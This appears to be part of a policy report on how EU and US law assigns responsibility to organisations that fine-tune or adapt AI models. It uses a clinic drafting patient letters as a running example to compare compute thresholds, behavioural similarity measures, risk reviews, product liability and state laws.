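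## Other tests of who is responsible for a modified model

The EU's rules for companies that modify a model depend mainly on how much compute the company used and what it uses the system for. Neither shows whether the model has become more dangerous. Suppose a private clinic downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10,000 of its consultation notes. The model then drafts letters to patients' family doctors, and a clinic doctor reads each draft. Fine-tuning improves the letters, but the model now refuses fewer harmful requests and occasionally adds a drug dose that isn't in the notes.

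Under the same assumptions as for the insurer's letters, the training takes 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP. This is about 1/330,000 of the one-third threshold, so the clinic is not a model provider by that measure. Drafting letters is probably not a high-risk use either. Other tests, some of which are already law, could lead to a different result.

### Comparing the model before and after

The most direct alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They set no threshold for either, because they consider the choice of threshold a matter of policy.

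One way is to compare capability profiles. Each version of the model gets a level in four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can do. The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the differences:

d = |O_1 − A_1| + |O_2 − A_2| + |O_3 − A_3| + |O_4 − A_4|

O stands for the original model's levels and A for the altered model's. If the clinic's model had levels of 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5 before training and 3.9, 3.5, 2.8 and 4.5 afterwards, the distance would be 0.3.

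Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. If one firm raises a level by 0.3 and a second firm raises it by another 0.3, the final level is 0.6 above the original. A compute threshold can miss this combined change if each firm stays below the threshold.

The other way is to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The proposed measure, called CAPA, adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

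κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between the two versions, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on about 65%. If the two versions agree on 90%, κ is 0.71, and if they agree on 70%, κ is 0.13. The two versions are equally accurate in both cases, so a capability profile might show no difference between them.

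This example counts only the option each model chose. The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model gives to every option, and it can produce a low score even for a model that hasn't changed. If a model always gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of three wrong options 10%, comparing it with itself gives a κ of 0. A regulator would need to compare the original model with itself to get a baseline before setting a threshold.

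Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles overall. They argue that a general-purpose model is defined by its wide range of tasks and that CAPA depends more heavily on the choice of questions. They report no experiments of their own, but cite earlier research in which models with similar answers judged each other's work more favourably and learned less from each other. This research suggests that CAPA measures a real similarity, but it does not show how much a typical fine-tuning run would change the score.

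The preferred measure covers what a model can do but not what it tends to do, which is a serious weakness for buyers. The clinic's model could have almost the same profile as before and still answer many more harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave this for future work. The distance also counts lost abilities the same way as gained ones, so a model that could no longer write software could count as new even though it had become no more dangerous.

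### Who would pay for the tests

The study doesn't settle who would pay for the testing, which it predicts would be "moderately burdensome". If modifiers paid, each would have to run the tests to find out whether it had any duties. Testing both versions might well cost the clinic more than the fine-tuning. Developers could reduce this cost by publishing the original model's profile, so that modifiers would have to test only their own version.

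Regulators could also pay for research that makes most of the tests unnecessary. Pacchiardi and colleagues outline an experiment on quantisation, storing a model's weights with less numerical precision. Researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a modifier could simply report that number.

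The effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. In He and colleagues' experiment, equally small sets of harmless examples weakened refusals to very different degrees. A rule based on the method and the amount of data would have treated those runs as identical.

### Adding a search for risks to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a cheaper test. They keep the one-third threshold but would also treat an organisation as a provider if a structured review, called consequence scanning, found that its modification created or increased a major risk. The review draws on the same engineering method that Bednarczyk and colleagues adapted for clinical summaries. The organisation lists the ways the modified model could fail, scores each one and considers who it would harm.

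One simpler rule would treat all fine-tuning as a substantial modification until tests showed otherwise. This fits the AI Act's focus on risk but would overburden small firms. Another would rely on compute alone, which is easy to apply but misses small training runs with large effects and does not cover changes to prompts or document stores.

Their examples show how the combined test would work. A model that searches an ordinary company archive would raise no major new risk, but one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually wouldn't make the organisation a provider, but fine-tuning on news reports that name people would, because the model might falsely accuse someone of a crime.

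However, Hacker and Holweg would not treat a firm as a model provider just because its assistant retrieved an outdated maintenance manual and a worker was hurt. The fault lies in the document store, which the firm already has a reason to keep current because the worker could sue.

The clinic's notes are more like the news reports than the industrial data. A review would probably find a serious risk that the model invents medical facts about a patient, and another that it reveals details from someone else's notes. The clinic could therefore become a provider even if its training run falls below the compute threshold.

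The weak point is that the organisation reviews itself, with no fixed definition of a major risk and an incentive not to find one. A review on paper can also miss effects that appear only in testing. For example, reading the clinic's notes would not reveal that training on them had weakened the model's refusals. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly, but they classify minor fine-tuning as generally insubstantial unless the review finds a problem.

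They also suggest lighter duties than the Act now gives a new provider. An organisation that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks of that change before release. For a minor modification, it would need only an internal analysis and documentation.

One of their legal arguments could affect even companies that don't modify a model. They would extend the Act's own-name rule for high-risk systems to general-purpose models by analogy. A firm called Prompt Company that offered its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would then be a model provider, but it could avoid this by choosing a name like "UnicornGPT".

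Companies don't necessarily read the law this way. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own brand. The company concluded that it was not a model provider because it had only added prompts and retrieval, but it still keeps technical documentation as a precaution. The clinic could sensibly do the same, since it will need a record of its training data and settings anyway to find the cause of any error.

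### Duties for modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues approach the problem from the regulator's side. They compare three policies, which can also be combined.

| Policy | Main advantage | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for modifiers | A regulator can act directly against whoever increased the risk | There are thousands of modifiers, and many lack the expertise or access to find the risks |
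| Duties for original developers | They are fewer and have more resources | They can't foresee every change or control weights that others have downloaded |
| Guidance and tort law | Neither requires a new set of regulations | Guidance is voluntary, and victims may be unable to prove that a company was careless |

They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups straight away. Any regulation of the original developers should also require them to consider how customers might modify their models. A developer might test whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, leave a safety margin for likely changes, or monitor what customers do through its API. Governments should meanwhile track harm from modified models and add duties for some modifiers if the other measures are not enough.

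This order reflects the cost of regulating so many organisations. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Start-ups might leave the market or ignore rules they couldn't afford to follow. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm caused by a modification, although it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm.

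They don't conclude that small modifications are harmless. They cite research on ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test results more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A threshold of one-third of the original compute would miss such improvements.

If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest covering only those that change an already regulated model and meet one of two conditions:

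- They have intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way.
- They have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, much greater ability at dangerous tasks or heavy use of compute.

A modifier that met either condition would register with the authorities. It would then have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

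The word "knowingly" creates a problem because the clinic may have no duties at all if it never tests the modified model. Suppose it runs 330 harmful requests through both versions and finds that harmful answers have risen from one to 53. If it uses the model anyway, it has arguably altered the safeguards knowingly and would have to register. A warning from the developer that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals would make ignorance a weaker excuse, but it might also bring thousands of modifiers whose changes are harmless under the rule.

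### The new Product Liability Directive

Unlike those proposals, the EU's new Product Liability Directive is law. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, an organisation counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

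Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. This would be simpler for companies, but the Act defines the term only for high-risk systems, and the clinic's letter-writing model probably isn't part of one. A court might then apply the directive's own definition and find that training which led to invented doses had increased a hazard, which could make the clinic a manufacturer but not a provider.

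The clinic would also have to make the model available on the market. It clearly does so if it sells the model to other clinics. If only its own doctors use the model, the clinic can argue that it has not supplied the model to anyone, although a court might treat the first use of the modified version as putting a product into service.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. A patient harmed by a wrong dose could claim under it, but a patient whose letter falsely mentioned alcoholism would generally have to rely on national tort law. Under tort law the patient usually has to prove that the clinic was at fault, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model. Claims under the directive are easier to prove because courts can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm in some complex cases.

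A new manufacturer is not liable for defects outside the part it modified. An engineer may be able to find the faulty part of a physical product, but fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so Hacker and Holweg recommend comparing the outputs of the original and modified versions. Suppose 1,000 test letters from the original contain no invented doses and 1,000 from the clinic's version contain 18. The fine-tuning is the likely cause, so the clinic should bear the liability. If the counts are ten and 30, both companies may be liable.

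The clinic needs a copy of the original model to make this comparison, but the developer may have withdrawn it by the time a patient sues. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public repository of original models. They also propose that courts presume the developer was at fault if it deposited no copy, unless it can show otherwise. This presumption would require new legislation. Until then, the clinic should keep its own copy.

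### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. New York's RAISE Act was amended in 2026 to largely follow California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws concern the largest developers. The clinic's training run is about one sixteen-millionth of the threshold. Fine-tuning another developer's very large model would not by itself make the clinic a frontier developer under California's law.

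Colorado instead regulates software that helps make important decisions about people. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and some other services. The law applies to software if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Insurance includes claims decisions, so the insurer's household claims assistant could be covered in Colorado even though it is not high-risk in the EU.

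A company that modifies such software becomes a "developer" if it deliberately and materially changes its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use, and this brings the software under the law. The amount of training doesn't matter. A company that develops a system for internal use and does not make it available to others for such decisions is not a developer. Most organisations that adapt a system for their own staff will therefore remain deployers.

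In Colorado, a developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. It must also notify them of updates likely to materially affect the output, including changes to the model's weights. Many buyers elsewhere have to negotiate for this right. The deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable.

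The definition of a substantial modification is weak because it covers a change of use but not a change of behaviour. Suppose an employer fine-tunes a recruiting system it bought, and the system begins to rank older applicants lower. The vendor remains the developer because the use is the same, even though the system may now behave very differently from the one it sold. The rules on compensation partly correct this. The law firm Finnegan explains that courts in discrimination cases divide liability according to each company's share of the fault. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract clauses that would make one company cover the cost of another's own discriminatory acts.

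As of early December 2026, the Colorado law was not yet in effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May to replace the state's broader 2024 AI Act. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In April, a federal judge had paused enforcement of the 2024 Act until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules for the new law on 11 August but appeared not to have published a final version by early December.

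### Where the tests disagree about the clinic

The table applies each test to the clinic as described, with the model drafting letters for the clinic's own doctors. The last two rows assume the clinic is in the US.

| Test | The clinic's position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Not a model provider | About 330,000 times as much training |
| Capability profiles | Probably still the same model | A broad gain or loss of abilities |
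| Individual answers | Depends on the questions | Questions on medicine, or on requests it should refuse |
| Compute plus a search for risks | Probably a provider | Good evidence that the risks to patients are minor |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | Probably no duties | Finding out that training weakened the safeguards |
| Product Liability Directive | Arguably not a manufacturer | Selling the model to other clinics |
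| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Training on the scale of the largest developers |
| Colorado's law | Probably not covered | Using the model to help decide who gets care |

Hacker and Holweg's test is the only one likely to make the clinic a provider now, because it depends on what the notes contain and what could happen to patients. That result is defensible for a model that invents doses. But the same would apply to nearly every clinic that fine-tunes on patient records, and a clinic with five doctors may have nobody who can write the documentation required of a model provider.

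If the clinic sold its model to 20 other clinics, the compute threshold and both behavioural measures would give the same result, because the weights and the compute would not change. But the clinic could now be a manufacturer under the directive. Patients elsewhere would depend on a model their own doctors had not trained and perhaps had not tested, so it makes sense for the seller's responsibility to grow.

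The clinic could also keep the model in-house and, with only a new prompt, have it rank patients by how urgently they need an appointment. In Colorado, the clinic would then have a deployer's duties unless an exemption applied, because the model would influence access to health care. Holland & Knight notes special provisions for organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the duties don't apply to medical devices under federal oversight. In the EU, the new purpose could make the clinic the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, for instance if the ranking were used for emergency patients. The comparison of capability profiles would show no change, because the weights would be the same.
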